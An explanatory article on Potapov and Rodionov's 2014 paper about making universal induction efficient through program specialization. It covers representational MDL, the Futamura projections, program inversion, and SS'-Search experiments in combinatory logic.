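# Potapov and Rodionov's "Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization"

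## The problem: finding patterns in many strings with a fully general method

*Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization* is a paper by Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, two researchers in the Russian group AIDEUS. They presented it in Quebec City in August 2014 at AGI 2014, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, machine intelligence roughly as broad as a person's), and it appears on pages 133–142 of the proceedings. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography *Professor Alexey S. Potapov*, AIDEUS aims at the "creation of (safe) AGI", and Potapov also headed an image analysis laboratory at the Vavilov State Optical Institute. The paper's motivating examples come from computer vision, reflecting that background.

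The paper starts from a method that can find any pattern a computer can express but takes far too long to be practical. Potapov and Rodionov ask whether a program could turn this method into fast methods for particular kinds of data. They propose doing this by specialization, which means rewriting a program for a fixed value of one of its inputs.

### Universal induction

Induction is the step from particular observations to a rule that accounts for them. In universal induction the observations form a string of symbols, $x$, and the rule is a computer program that prints $x$. Many programs print the same string. The method picks the shortest:

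$$p^* = \arg\min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $l(p)$ is the length of the program $p$, and $U$ is the reference machine, a universal computer (one that can imitate any other) whose language stays fixed throughout. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so one has to choose $U$ before comparing programs. The shortest program that produces $x$, written $p^*$, counts as the best model of the data, and its length is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$.

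The reason to prefer short programs is that a program much shorter than its output must be exploiting some regularity in that output. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare two thousand-digit numbers, one random and the other a row of 9s. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the best program for the random number has all thousand digits written into it.

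Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory in the 1960s, predicted from all the programs that reproduce the data, weighting each by $2^{-l(p)}$. Potapov and Rodionov keep only the shortest program, for simplicity. Solomonoff (2010), in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, accepts that the two approaches give about the same predictions when one model is much better than the rest. When several models are about equally good, using only one leads to overconfidence.

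Potapov and Rodionov call the method universal for two reasons. Its space of models is Turing-complete, meaning that it contains every program a computer could run, so any computable regularity is in there somewhere. And its measure of simplicity depends only weakly on the choice of machine. If $u$ is an interpreter that lets $U$ run programs written for another universal machine $V$, then putting $u$ in front of any $V$-program gives a $U$-program with the same output, and so

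$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + l(u)$$

where $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity on each machine. The length of $u$ is the same for every $x$.

The constant in that guarantee may be large, and for short strings it can outweigh everything else. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that for any string, however complex, one can design a universal machine that gives it a complexity of 1. They regard such machines as pathological, but admit that nobody has rigorously defined a "natural" one. The same difficulty arises in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, a 2026 paper on learned predictors, which shows that changing the reference machine preserves the form of its performance guarantee, but with constants that grow exponentially in the length of the translation between machines.

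Solomonoff saw this dependence as an opportunity, since a well-chosen machine can encode prior knowledge about the data while remaining universal. Potapov and Rodionov partly agree, but they argue that a good reference machine makes some simple regularities practical to find, but not the more complex ones.

### What the search costs

No algorithm can compute $p^*$ for every string $x$. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints $x$, we have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running and might still print $x$ and stop, and because of Turing's halting problem, no general procedure can tell whether they ever will.

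Silva (2026) points out in *The program is still there* that uncomputability prevents anyone from certifying that a program is the shortest, but a search can still find a short program where one exists. One can run all programs side by side and keep the shortest that has printed $x$ so far, which *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes as computing ever better upper bounds on the complexity of $x$. Solomonoff goes further and regards incomputability as unavoidable in a fully general method. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by writing a 1 at each step where the predictor assigns 1 a probability below one half, and a 0 otherwise. The predictor's error is then at least one half at every step, so every computable method of induction has data on which it fails badly.

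The usual computable substitute for the search for $p^*$ is Levin search. Leonid Levin showed in 1973 that any search problem with quickly checkable answers has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and an additive term. His *Universal Sequential Search Problems* states the theorem without proof. Solomonoff describes a simple version, which starts with a small time budget $B$. Each program $p$ gets a share $B \cdot 2^{-l(p)}$, so every additional bit of length halves the share, and runs until it halts or its share runs out. If no program prints $x$, the search doubles $B$ and starts again. A program that never halts uses only its share in each round, so it can't stall the search.

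If $T(p)$ is the time that $p$ takes to run, the whole search ends after at most about $2 \cdot 2^{l(p)}\,T(p)$ steps for any program $p$ that prints $x$. Potapov and Rodionov accordingly put the cost of finding $p^*$ at an amount proportional to

$$2^{l(p^*)}\,T(p^*)$$

Levin search looks for a small value of $l(p) + \log_2 T(p)$, known as Levin complexity, so it may return a program a few bits longer than $p^*$ but much faster.

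The first factor makes the search slow, because it doubles with each extra bit of program length. If testing a program takes a microsecond, finding a 20-bit program takes about a second, a 30-bit program 18 minutes, a 40-bit program nearly 13 days, and a 50-bit program about 36 years. When programs are written in ordinary text, each added character increases the search time even more, because a character carries several bits. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) counts about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ candidate programs of ten characters, with 128 characters to choose from.

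Conversely, describing the same solution in fewer bits can save an enormous amount of computing time. In Solomonoff's example, a solution has a prior probability of $10^{-16}$, which corresponds to a code of about 53 bits. At a microsecond per test, the search takes about 330 years. With a code half as long, it would take 1.7 minutes.

Potapov and Rodionov state, without proof, that nobody can reduce the exponential estimate without giving up universality or optimality, or imposing restrictions. Silva has since proved a similar result for searches whose only information about a candidate is how much of the data it reproduces, a class that includes Levin search and evolutionary methods. In the worst case, such searches need exponentially many trials. Under stated conditions, each bit of structural knowledge built into the search removes at most one bit of searching. Methods that derive the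 program's structure from the data can escape the bound, but Silva's own method of this kind does so by missing many programs. These results fit the position that Potapov and Rodionov took in 2014. They wanted a method that does much better on data with particular properties and remains universal elsewhere, rather than one that does better on all data.

### Mass induction

The particular properties they have in mind are regularities that many pieces of data share. Mass induction is the task of explaining a whole set of strings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each by its own description, when the strings have something in common. One could treat the set as a single long string and look for the shortest program that prints all of it, but that program would be long and the search for it hopeless. Potapov and Rodionov split the explanation in two. A single program $S$, the representation, serves all the strings.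 Each string then gets its own model $y_i$, an input that makes $S$ print that string, so that $S(y_i) = x_i$. (More exactly, the machine $U$ receives $S$ followed by $y_i$.)

The best representation is the one that makes the total as short as possible:

$$S^* = \arg\min_S \Big[\, l(S) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} l(y_i^*) \Big], \qquad y_i^* = \arg\min_{y} \{\, l(y) : S(y) = x_i \,\}$$

Both terms are needed because minimizing only one can produce a bad representation. A program that copies its input to its output is very short, but each model is then as long as the string itself. If $S$ instead stores all $n$ strings and uses each $y_i$ as an index, the models are tiny but $S$ is as long as the data. A good representation contains what the strings share, so that each model only has to describe what is specific to its string.

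The criterion comes from earlier work. Potapov and Rodionov (2012), in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, a paper for that year's AGI conference, explain what goes wrong when one looks for the shortest program for each string separately. The separate complexities then add up to far more than the complexity of the whole set:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_U(x_i) \gg K_U(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n)$$

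The excess is shared information that every separate program has to repeat. If a thousand strings all begin with the same 1,000 random bits and each ends with 20 random bits of its own, a program for any one of them needs about 1,020 bits. A thousand separate programs therefore take roughly a million bits, nearly all of them copies of the same block. If the representation $S$ instead contains the block and a short instruction to append the input, $S$ takes a little over 1,000 bits and each model takes 20, for a total of about 21,000 bits.

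Potapov and Rodionov express this with conditional complexity, $K_U(x_i \mid S)$, the length of the shortest description of $x_i$ for someone who already has $S$:

$$K_U(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n) \approx \min_S \Big[\, l(S) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} K_U(x_i \mid S) \Big]$$

The two sides are only approximately equal because models built independently usually still share some information, even under a good representation, and the sum counts that information more than once. The 2012 paper accepts this redundancy because splitting the search greatly reduces the computation required, since the amounts needed for the separate model searches are added instead of multiplied. It suggests removing some of the redundancy by describing the models themselves with a higher-level representation.

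Potapov had already named this rule the representational minimum description length principle. Under the ordinary minimum description length principle, a standard tool in statistics, the best model of some data minimises the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with its help. The representational version applies this at two levels. Within a given representation, the best model for each string is the one that gives the shortest total description of that string. The best representation is the one that minimises its own length plus the lengths of all those descriptions. Potapov and Rodionov keep the representation $S$ separate from the models because $S$ describes a class of problems and each model describes one instance of it, though for a single string the two might as well be parts of one longer program.

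The reference machine matters less once a representation is in place. Any representation for one universal machine can be converted into an equivalent one for another by putting an interpreter for the first machine in front of it. The two representations assign the same conditional complexity to every string. The choice of machine therefore affects which representation one finds, but not which models one chooses within equivalent representations.

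There is some evidence that the principle works on real data. In 2009 Gurov and Potapov, in *Investigation of OCT Images Descriptions on the Base of Representational MDL Principle*, applied it to optical coherence tomography, a technique for imaging the layers inside living tissue. They compared three representations, the simplest of which treated every pixel as independent and needed 212,204 bits to describe one image. Dividing the image into regions, each with its own distribution of brightness, reduced this to 184,672 bits. Letting brightness also vary smoothly within a region, as it does when deeper tissue returns less light, reduced it to 175,096. Over 20 images, the division into regions shortened descriptions by an average factor of 1.10, and the smooth variation shortened them by a further factor of 1.03. The shorter descriptions also went with more plausible layers. But the comparison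 left out the lengths of the representations themselves, on the grounds that these differed little, and people had written all three by hand. The study supports using the criterion to rank representations, but doesn't address how a machine might come up with one.

### Generative and descriptive representations

The representations described so far are generative, meaning they rebuild the data from the short model. Most working software goes in the opposite direction. For example, a filter takes an image and outputs its edges or a list of feature points (distinctive spots that a program can find again in another picture). Potapov and Rodionov call such a program a descriptive representation, $S'$. It computes the model directly from the data, $y_i = S'(x_i)$.

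A descriptive representation is attractive in practice because it finds the model for each new string in a single run. With only a generative representation, one has to search for each model by trying on the order of $2^{l(y_i^*)}$ inputs.

An edge filter lacks a way to be scored. With a generative representation, one can run $S$ on the model and check that it reproduces the original string exactly. No information has been lost, so the length of the description is a fair measure of how much information the data contain. With an edge filter, one can measure the length of the output but cannot tell from it how much of the image the filter discarded. A filter that returned a single 0 for every image would produce the shortest possible models, and a criterion based only on length would rank it first.

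Potapov and Rodionov explain why inspecting the filter does not easily settle the matter. Each feature gives information about the image only indirectly, as a constraint the image must satisfy. With enough features, one could in principle reconstruct the image. But this is difficult when the features are non-linear functions of the pixels, and the formula for the features does not readily show whether the solution is unique. They compare the situation to programs in Prolog, where the programmer states conditions on the answer without saying how to build it. So descriptive representations, though fast, cannot simply replace generative ones in universal induction.

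Narrow methods, which are efficient but can express only a limited class of regularities, also rely on representations. A computer vision system usually processes each image independently using the same representation, such as Fourier or wavelet transforms, contours or feature points. Potapov and Rodionov (2014) observe that this is mass induction in a model space that is not Turing-complete. This restriction makes such systems fast, but it also makes their success depend on how well the model space fits the data. In *Comparative analysis of structural representations of images*, Potapov (2008) found, for instance, that the best algorithm for segmenting aerospace images was not the best one for indoor images. Potapov and Rodionov note that in narrow AI, it is mostly people who fit the model space to the data, building both the representation and the procedure that finds models within it by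 hand.

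## Specialization and the two theorems

To automate this work, Potapov and Rodionov turn to specialization. Suppose a program $p$ takes two inputs, and we know in advance that the first will always be $x_0$. A specializer, $\mathrm{spec}$, takes $p$ and $x_0$ and returns a new program that needs only the remaining input:

$$\mathrm{spec}(p, x_0)(y) = p(x_0, y) \quad \text{for all } y$$

In this definition $x_0$ and $y$ can be any inputs, not only data and models. The paper's example is a program that raises $x$ to the power $n$ with a loop. For $n = 2$, a specializer can replace it with a program that computes $x \cdot x$ directly.

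Leuschel and Bruynooghe (2002), in *Logic program specialisation through partial deduction*, work through a similar case. Their program returns $x$ if $n = 1$, and otherwise multiplies $x$ by the result of calling itself with $n - 1$. Once $n$ is fixed at 5, the specializer can carry out the tests and subtractions and expand the recursive calls, because none of this requires knowing $x$. It can't do the multiplications without $x$, so it leaves them in the new program, which computes $x \cdot x \cdot x \cdot x \cdot x$ and can't compute any other power.

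Cook and Lämmel's *Tutorial on Online Partial Evaluation* (2011) builds a specializer by modifying an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Where an ordinary interpreter would stop with an error at a variable that has no value, theirs copies the expression into the new program and continues. This works well when the known input controls the loops. If we instead fix the base at 2 and leave the exponent unknown, their simplest version never finishes, because it can't determine when to stop unrolling the recursion. A better version records the functions it has started specializing and inserts calls back to them, but the program it produces is hardly different from the original.

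### The three projections

The best-known use of specialization is to turn interpreters into compilers. An interpreter $\mathrm{int}_L$ for a language $L$ takes two inputs, a program $p_L$ and that program's own data $x$. Applying the definition of $\mathrm{spec}$ three times gives the Futamura–Turchin projections:

$$\mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{int}_L, p_L)(x) = \mathrm{int}_L(p_L, x)$$

$$\mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{spec}, \mathrm{int}_L)(p_L) = \mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{int}_L, p_L)$$

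$$\mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{spec}, \mathrm{spec})(\mathrm{int}_L) = \mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{spec}, \mathrm{int}_L)$$

Yoshihiko Futamura published the idea in 1971, and Valentin Turchin developed related methods in Russia in the same decade. Williams and Perugini (2016), in *Revisiting the Futamura Projections*, illustrate the projections with an interpreter for the language C that runs as machine code:

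- Specializing the interpreter to one C program gives a machine-code program that does the same job. The specializer has in effect compiled it.
- Specializing the specializer to the interpreter gives a compiler, which does this for any C program.
- Specializing the specializer to itself gives a compiler generator. It turns a C interpreter into a C compiler, and a Perl interpreter into a Perl compiler.

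The last two projections require a specializer that can process its own code. Such specializers exist for C, Scheme and Prolog, but Williams and Perugini consider the projections impractical with these tools, partly because of poor performance. Cook and Lämmel write that the field has largely given up on Futamura's goal of generating compilers automatically.

### From compilers to AI

Potapov and Rodionov credit Kahn (1984), in *Partial Evaluation, Programming Methodology, and Artificial Intelligence*, with noticing that specialization could produce efficient narrow methods from inefficient general ones. Kahn was mainly concerned with better programming tools for AI researchers, but speculated at the end about a more direct link between AI and partial evaluation. One task Kahn hoped to partly automate was the intertwining of "generate and test", where a program produces candidate solutions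 and checks them, as the search for models does.

Khudobakhshov (2013), in *Metacomputations and Program-Based Knowledge Representation*, brought the idea into AGI research. The paper considers a program that predicts the next state of the world from past experience and the current state. Specializing this predictor to the experience gives a model of the world, and specializing the specializer to the predictor gives a generator of such models. More generally, if $pd$ is the description of a problem, then a narrow AI for that problem is

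$$nAI = \mathrm{spec}(AGI, pd)$$

and the approach saves time whenever

$$t_{\mathrm{spec}}(AGI, pd) + t_{nAI} < t_{AGI}(pd)$$

That is, specialization gives a speed-up only if specializing the general system and then running the result takes less time than running the general system on the problem. Khudobakhshov doesn't show that any particular system meets this condition. When there is only one problem to solve, the time saved on it has to exceed the time spent on specialization. Mass induction is more favourable because one specialized program can be used for many strings, and Potapov and Rodionov chose it because they expected the benefits to be more evident there. They describe their paper as the first attempt to analyse the specialization of a concrete model of universal intelligence.

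### Which program to specialize

Potapov and Rodionov start from a general method, RSearch (representation search), which extends Levin search to mass induction. It divides its time among the programs $S$ as Levin search does. For each $S$ and each string $x_i$, it tries all possible inputs $y_i$. It stops as soon as some $S$ has a model for every string.

The part of RSearch that looks for the model of one string under a given representation is MSearch (model search). It is an exhaustive search for the shortest $y$ such that $S(y) = x$, and so

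$$S(\mathrm{MSearch}(S, x)) = x$$

RSearch can select a bad representation because it stops at the first success, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. The time until $S$ succeeds depends mostly on the length of $S$ plus the length of its longest model, whereas the criterion for a good representation adds up the lengths of all the models. In the example with a thousand strings that share a block, the good representation has a little over 1,000 bits and 20-bit models, while a program that only copies its input has a few bits and 1,020-bit models. RSearch would take about equally long to succeed with either, and would probably succeed with the copying program first, even though its descriptions total about a million bits instead of 21,000. To find the best representation, RSearch would have to continue after its first success and compare totals. The theorems avoid this problem because they take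 the best $S$ as given.

The most direct way to apply the projections is to treat $S$ as an interpreter and the models as its programs. Then $\mathrm{spec}(S, y_i)$ is a program that prints $x_i$ directly, and $\mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{spec}, S)$ is a compiler for models. Potapov and Rodionov don't expect this to improve efficiency significantly, because one can compile a model only after finding it, and finding it takes most of the time. Running $S$ faster shortens each trial, but the number of trials doubles with every bit of the model, so doubling the speed of $S$ saves only as much time as shortening the model by one bit. One has to specialize the search itself to gain more.

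### The theorems

MSearch takes two inputs, the representation $S$ and the string $x$. In mass induction $S$ stays the same while $x$ changes, so we can specialize MSearch to $S$:

$$S' = \mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{MSearch}, S)$$

By the definition of $\mathrm{spec}$, $S'(x) = \mathrm{MSearch}(S, x)$ for all $x$. Substituting this into the equation for MSearch gives

$$S(S'(x)) = x \quad \text{for all } x$$

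By Theorem 1, if $S$ is the best representation for a set of strings, specializing MSearch to $S$ gives a program $S'$ that returns the shortest model of each string $x_i$ and makes the total $\sum_i l(S'(x_i))$ as small as $S$ allows. Both properties follow from the fact that MSearch returns the shortest model of each string.

$S'$ maps the data directly to the model, so it is a descriptive representation. Unlike an ordinary image filter, it has a matching $S$, which we can run on the model to check that it reproduces the original string.

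Theorem 2 applies the second projection, with MSearch in place of the interpreter. Let $\mathrm{Inv}' = \mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{spec}, \mathrm{MSearch})$. Then $\mathrm{Inv}'(S) = \mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{MSearch}, S) = S'$, and therefore

$$S(\mathrm{Inv}'(S)(x)) = x \quad \text{for all } S, x$$

$\mathrm{Inv}'$ takes any representation and returns a program that undoes it. Potapov and Rodionov admit that the theorem might seem trivial, but they value it because it connects specialization with program inversion, which researchers usually treat as a separate and harder task.

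The third projection, $\mathrm{spec}(\mathrm{spec}, \mathrm{spec})$, turns MSearch into $\mathrm{Inv}'$, so Potapov and Rodionov describe it as a generator of procedures for solving inverse problems. They think this projection requires too much of a specializer, which would have to optimize itself without knowing what programs or data it will later receive. They suggest that $\mathrm{spec}$ should instead improve itself while it runs, as concrete data come in.

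In both theorems $S'$ is a right inverse of $S$, so applying $S'$ to a string and then $S$ to the result gives the string back. $S'$ need not be a left inverse, that is, $S'(S(y))$ need not equal $y$ for every $y$. Suppose that $S$ prints one 1 for each symbol of its input. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 all produce 11, and $S'(11)$ can be only one of them, say 00. Then $S'(S(10)) = 00$. The same happens when $S$ is an interpreter for a universal machine, since many programs print the same string and $S'$ returns only a shortest one. This does no harm for induction, because we want to recover the data, not a particular description of them.

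### When the equations hold

Potapov and Rodionov state the theorems for all $x$, without mentioning that they can only hold for strings that $S$ can produce. For example, if $S$ puts a 0 in front of its input, it never produces a string that starts with 1. Given such a string, MSearch tries candidates forever. $S'$ behaves exactly like MSearch by definition, so it must also run forever.

The program we would like to get for this $S$ removes the first bit and stops even on strings that start with 1, so strictly speaking it is not a specialization of MSearch, although it agrees with MSearch wherever a model exists. A useful specializer needs some freedom to change what a program does on inputs where the original never finishes. Some methods allow this. Turchin (1993), in *Program transformation with metasystem transitions*, notes that supercompilation, Turchin's more powerful relative of partial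 evaluation, may produce a program that gives results on more inputs than the original.

MSearch can also fail on strings that do have a model, because $S$ may run forever on some candidates. Running the candidates in parallel keeps it from getting stuck, but leaves the same uncertainty about unfinished candidates as in the search for $p^*$. So for an arbitrary $S$, MSearch isn't guaranteed both to stop and to return the shortest model. It does both if $S$ halts on every input and can produce the string, which is a reasonable assumption for the representations that narrow methods use.

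### Earlier work on program inversion

Glück and Kawabe (2006) distinguish an inverse interpreter from a program inverter in *The Structure of a Program Inverter*. An inverse interpreter takes a program and an output and finds an input that gives this output. A program inverter takes only the program and returns a new program that computes inputs from outputs. In these terms, MSearch is an inverse interpreter and $\mathrm{Inv}'$ is a program inverter. Theorem 2 then amounts to claiming that specializing a specializer to an inverse interpreter gives a program inverter.

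That claim was well known by 2014. Glück and Sørensen (1996), in *A Roadmap to Metacomputation by Supercompilation*, set out the same construction starting from the Universal Resolving Algorithm (URA), an inverse interpreter that goes back to Turchin. Instead of trying complete inputs one by one, URA runs the program on an unknown input and splits into cases whenever the next step depends on the unknown part. The constructions line up as follows:

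| Step | Starting from an interpreter | Starting from MSearch | Starting from URA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialize the starting program to one program | compiled program | $S'$ | inverse program |
| Specialize the specializer to the starting program | compiler | $\mathrm{Inv}'$ | program inverter |
| Specialize the specializer to itself | compiler generator | generator of procedures for inverse problems | inverter generator |

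Glück and Sørensen had a similar motive, which was that URA can be slow at inverting programs for which people know much faster inverses. They mention that researchers had already used self-application to derive binary subtraction from binary addition. Turchin had also worked through an example by hand, inverting a function by supercompiling an interpreter. Potapov and Rodionov cite neither work, but they do cite Khudobakhshov, who mentions that a specializer and URA together yield a program inverter and an inverter generator.

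So the link between specialization and inversion was already known, and Potapov and Rodionov added the connection to induction. When several inputs give the same output, inversion methods usually look for any one of them or for all of them. MSearch looks for the shortest, so the resulting inverse is the one that universal induction requires. They also added the interpretation of $S'$ as a descriptive representation, and so as a counterpart to the hand-built methods of computer vision.

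More recently, Glück and Normann (2024) showed in *Inversion by Partial Evaluation* that specializing an inverse interpreter can produce efficient programs, at least under favourable conditions. They used reversible Turing machines, simple computers that can run backwards because each step has only one possible predecessor. Their main example was a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. They inverted an interpreter for reversible Turing machines and specialized it to the adding machine, which gave a program that subtracts 1. They also inverted the adding machine itself and specialized the ordinary interpreter to the result. The two programs were identical except for their labels, and neither still contained the interpreter's steps for looking up rules. The two methods also agreed for the other machines they tried.

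But an inverse interpreter for reversible machines doesn't need to search, because each state has at most one predecessor, whereas searching is all MSearch does. Glück and Normann expect similar results to be harder to achieve in ordinary programming languages, where inversion remains difficult.

### How much faster S' would be

The definition of $\mathrm{spec}$ contains no requirement about speed. A specializer would satisfy it by simply storing $p$ and $x_0$ with an instruction to run $p$ on $x_0$ and whatever input arrives. Kleene's s-m-n theorem, a basic result of computability theory, guarantees that specialization in this sense is always possible. Leuschel and Bruynooghe point out that Kleene's construction often gives functions that take more work to evaluate than the original. They also note that the standard correctness conditions for specializing logic programs allow a specializer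 to return the original program unchanged.

With a specializer of this kind, $S'$ is MSearch with a copy of $S$ inside. Both theorems still hold, but finding a model takes as long as before. The theorems therefore establish what $S'$ computes, but not that it is fast. Potapov and Rodionov assume speed when they ask the reader to imagine a specializer that turns MSearch into a computationally efficient program.

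Potapov and Rodionov didn't try a real specializer on MSearch, but we can work out roughly what ordinary partial evaluation would do. Once $S$ is known, its output on every candidate is determined, and only the comparison with $x$ has to wait. The specializer could therefore run $S$ on all candidates in advance and store the results in a table. Looking up a string would then be quick, but a table for models of up to 30 bits covers about two billion candidates, and filling it takes as long as one exhaustive search. With no limit on model length, the specializer would never finish. Alternatively, it could keep the loop, as Cook and Lämmel's does when the exponent is unknown, but then $S'$ would still search. To arrive at "remove the first bit", the specializer would have to recognize a property of $S$ that holds for every input, which ordinary partial evaluation isn't designed to do.

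Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge much of this. Citing Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993), *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, they say that traditional techniques guarantee only a linear speed-up, meaning a constant factor. They consider this enough for compilers but not for induction. They are right about induction, because a search program that runs a thousand times faster can find models only about 10 bits longer in the same time.

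They add that some other techniques can give polynomial or even exponential speed-ups, but not reliably. One well-known success of supercompilation, mentioned by Khudobakhshov, is in searching a text for a word. It can turn a naive program that restarts the comparison at each position into the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which never goes back in the text. According to Glück and Sørensen, a specializer can do this only if it uses what each test reveals about the unknown input, which ordinary partial evaluation ignores. But the speed-up is at most a factor of about the length of the word, far less than MSearch would need.

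No algorithm can find the best specialization in every case, because the general problem is undecidable. Potapov and Rodionov observe that people somehow manage to specialize anyway. They leave open whether human intelligence is general and efficient because it specializes so well, or the other way round.

Potapov and Rodionov conclude that the theorems describe general properties of $S'$ but do not show how to build it. They think applying existing techniques directly to MSearch would be a valuable experiment, but it needs a representation to start from, and in mass induction $S$ is usually unknown as well. They therefore ran no specializer and searched for $S$ and $S'$ together.

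## Searching for both programs at once, and the tests on strings

Potapov and Rodionov call this joint search SS'-Search, a modified version of RSearch. For each representation $S$, RSearch looks for a separate model of every string, while SS'-Search looks for one program, $S'$, that computes all the models. To test a pair $(S, S')$, it runs $S'$ on each string $x_i$ to get a model $y_i$, then runs $S$ on $y_i$ and checks whether the output is $x_i$.

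Theorem 1 describes the desired $S'$, but SS'-Search does not derive $S'$ from $S$ or from MSearch. It tests each pair of $S$ and $S'$ only on the given strings. It favors pairs with short models, but doesn't check that each model is the shortest possible under $S$.

### What each search costs

Potapov and Rodionov compare three estimates of the number of candidates, leaving out the time needed to run them:

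| Search | Candidates, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| One joint search for $S$ and all the models | $2^{l(S)} \prod_i 2^{l(y_i)}$ |
| RSearch | $2^{l(S)} \sum_i 2^{l(y_i)}$ |
| SS'-Search | $2^{l(S)} \cdot 2^{l(S')}$ |

The numbers of possible representations, programs $S'$ and models can differ widely, as in Potapov and Rodionov's test set of 16 random 13-bit strings that all start with 0. The best representation is the one-symbol program `0`, which puts a 0 in front of its input, so each model consists of the other 12 bits. The matching $S'$ is `CK`, which removes the first symbol. The programming language has 11 symbols, including 0 and 1. If we ignore brackets and allow only 0 and 1 in the models, there are 11 possible one-symbol representations, 121 possible two-symbol programs $S'$, and 4,096 possible models for each string.

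A joint search then has $11 \times 4096^{16}$ candidates, or about $7 \times 10^{58}$. RSearch has $11 \times 16 \times 4096$, about 721,000, and SS'-Search has $11 \times 121 = 1{,}331$. RSearch tries the same inputs again for every string, so part of its disadvantage is avoidable. Comparing each output with all 16 strings at once would reduce the search to about 45,000 runs of a candidate program.

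The advantage of SS'-Search grows with the noise in the data, because each additional random bit per string doubles the work for RSearch but leaves `CK` unchanged. Potapov and Rodionov expect this to be common in sensory data, where models have to include a lot of incompressible noise. They also acknowledge that RSearch takes less work when $S'$ is longer than the models.

Potapov and Rodionov most value the saving on new strings. For a seventeenth string, `CK` replaces up to 4,096 trials with a single run. The representation can't produce a string that starts with 1, so if the new string does, comparing the rebuilt string with the original reveals the mismatch.

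### The autoencoder comparison

Potapov and Rodionov describe SS'-Search as a generalization of autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder that turns the input into a code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from that code. Training adjusts both together. SS'-Search also searches for the encoder $S'$ and the decoder $S$ together, but they can be any programs. Potapov and Rodionov (2018), in *Genetic algorithms with DNN-based trainable crossover as an example of partial specialization*, call the result "a sort of universal autoencoders".

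For this comparison, the 2014 paper cites Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Nonlinear ICA Through Low-Complexity Autoencoders* (1999). They trained autoencoders to reproduce their input using weights that could be specified in few bits. Their penalty on complexity covers all the weights, so it penalizes a complicated encoder as much as a complicated decoder.

The criterion in Potapov and Rodionov's experiments has no such charge for $S'$:

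$$S^* = \arg\min_S \Big[\, H_S\, l(S) + \sum_i \big( H_y\, l(y_i^*) + H_x\, d(x_i, S(y_i^*)) \big) \Big]$$

This is the earlier criterion with an added term that allows inexact solutions. The new term contains the edit distance $d$, the number of symbols one has to change, insert or delete to turn the output of $S$ into the real string. The weights $H_S$, $H_y$ and $H_x$ convert symbols into bits.

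The paper doesn't explain why the length of $S'$ isn't counted, but the reason is that $S'$ isn't part of the description. Anyone who has $S$ and the models can rebuild all the strings without it. In *A theory of incremental compression*, Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019) also count the length of the program that rebuilds the data, but not the length of the one that computes the description. Their use of paired programs "was inspired by SS'-Search".

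Searching for $S'$ as well still takes more computation. Franz and colleagues show that the time their algorithm needs to find a pair grows exponentially with the sum of the two programs' lengths. A short $S'$ also isn't necessarily fast. They prove that the shortest program for computing the description is always very short compared with the data, but the program in their proof works by exhaustive search. Similarly, an $S'$ consisting of MSearch and a copy of $S$ would do well on Potapov and Rodionov's criterion, which doesn't include running time. Only a limit on computation excludes such an $S'$, and their implementation does limit resources.

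### Programs made of combinators

The experiments use combinatory logic, a minimal programming language without variables, as the reference machine. A program is a string of symbols, some of which, the combinators, have rules for rewriting whatever follows them. Running the program means applying the rules until none applies. Potapov and Rodionov used nine combinators:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
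| `K x y → x` | drops the second item |
| `S x y z → x z (y z)` | gives `z` to both `x` and `y` |
| `B f g x → f (g x)` | groups the last two items |
| `b f g x → g (f x)` | does the same with `f` and `g` exchanged |
| `W x y → x y y` | repeats the second item |
| `M x → x x` | repeats its only item |
| `J a b c d → a b (a d c)` | repeats `a` and reorders the rest |
| `C f x y → f y x` | swaps the last two items |
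| `T x y → y x` | swaps two items |

Lower-case letters stand for any expression, except `b`, which is a combinator. The combinator `S` is unrelated to the representation $S$. The data symbols 0 and 1 have no rules, so a string such as 0110 is a program that produces itself. To apply a representation to a model, one writes the model after it. For example, `CK` followed by 011 becomes `K101` and then 11.

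The system extends an earlier one for single strings, described in *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013). Both use genetic programming, which changes and recombines a population of programs and keeps the best. In the 2013 version, two programs could exchange randomly chosen parts. A mutation deleted part of a program or replaced one symbol. Each round started with 2,000 programs and generated 4,000 candidates, and 500 rounds were usually enough for the population to settle. Combinatory logic suits this method because any rearrangement of its symbols is a valid program, though not always a useful one.

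In 2013 Potapov and Rodionov found that genetic programming solved some tasks that exhaustive search could not solve in a reasonable time. They found no tasks that only exhaustive search could solve. Results also depended on the choice of combinators. In about 27% of runs on a long row of zeros, a system with only `S` and `K` found a program that prints zeros forever. With `I`, `C`, `B` and `W` added, it found one in every run, but on a shorter row. For a string made of a random block and a partial copy of that block, the larger set reduced the success rate from 100% to about 60%.

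For mass induction, Potapov and Rodionov recombined each part of a solution separately, so that $S$ exchanged material only with other representations. They also found it useful to allow changes to only one part per round. Rodionov and Potapov's public code in *cl-lab* includes both RSearch (`rmdlga`) and SS'-Search (`sspirme`), and has separate tools for genetic and exhaustive search on single strings.

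### The five sets that SS'-Search solved

SS'-Search found exact solutions for five sets of strings. RSearch found exact solutions for two of them.

| Strings | RSearch | SS'-Search |
|---|---|---|
| 11100101, ten times | $S$ = `1110`, every model 0101; exact but not optimal | $S$ = `W110010`, $S'$ = `J(bMJK)T`, every model 1 |
| 16 random strings starting with 0, e.g. 0101101101010 | only inexact solutions, e.g. $S$ = `B(BW(BWM)(01))` with models such as 10111 | $S$ = `0`, $S'$ = `CK` |
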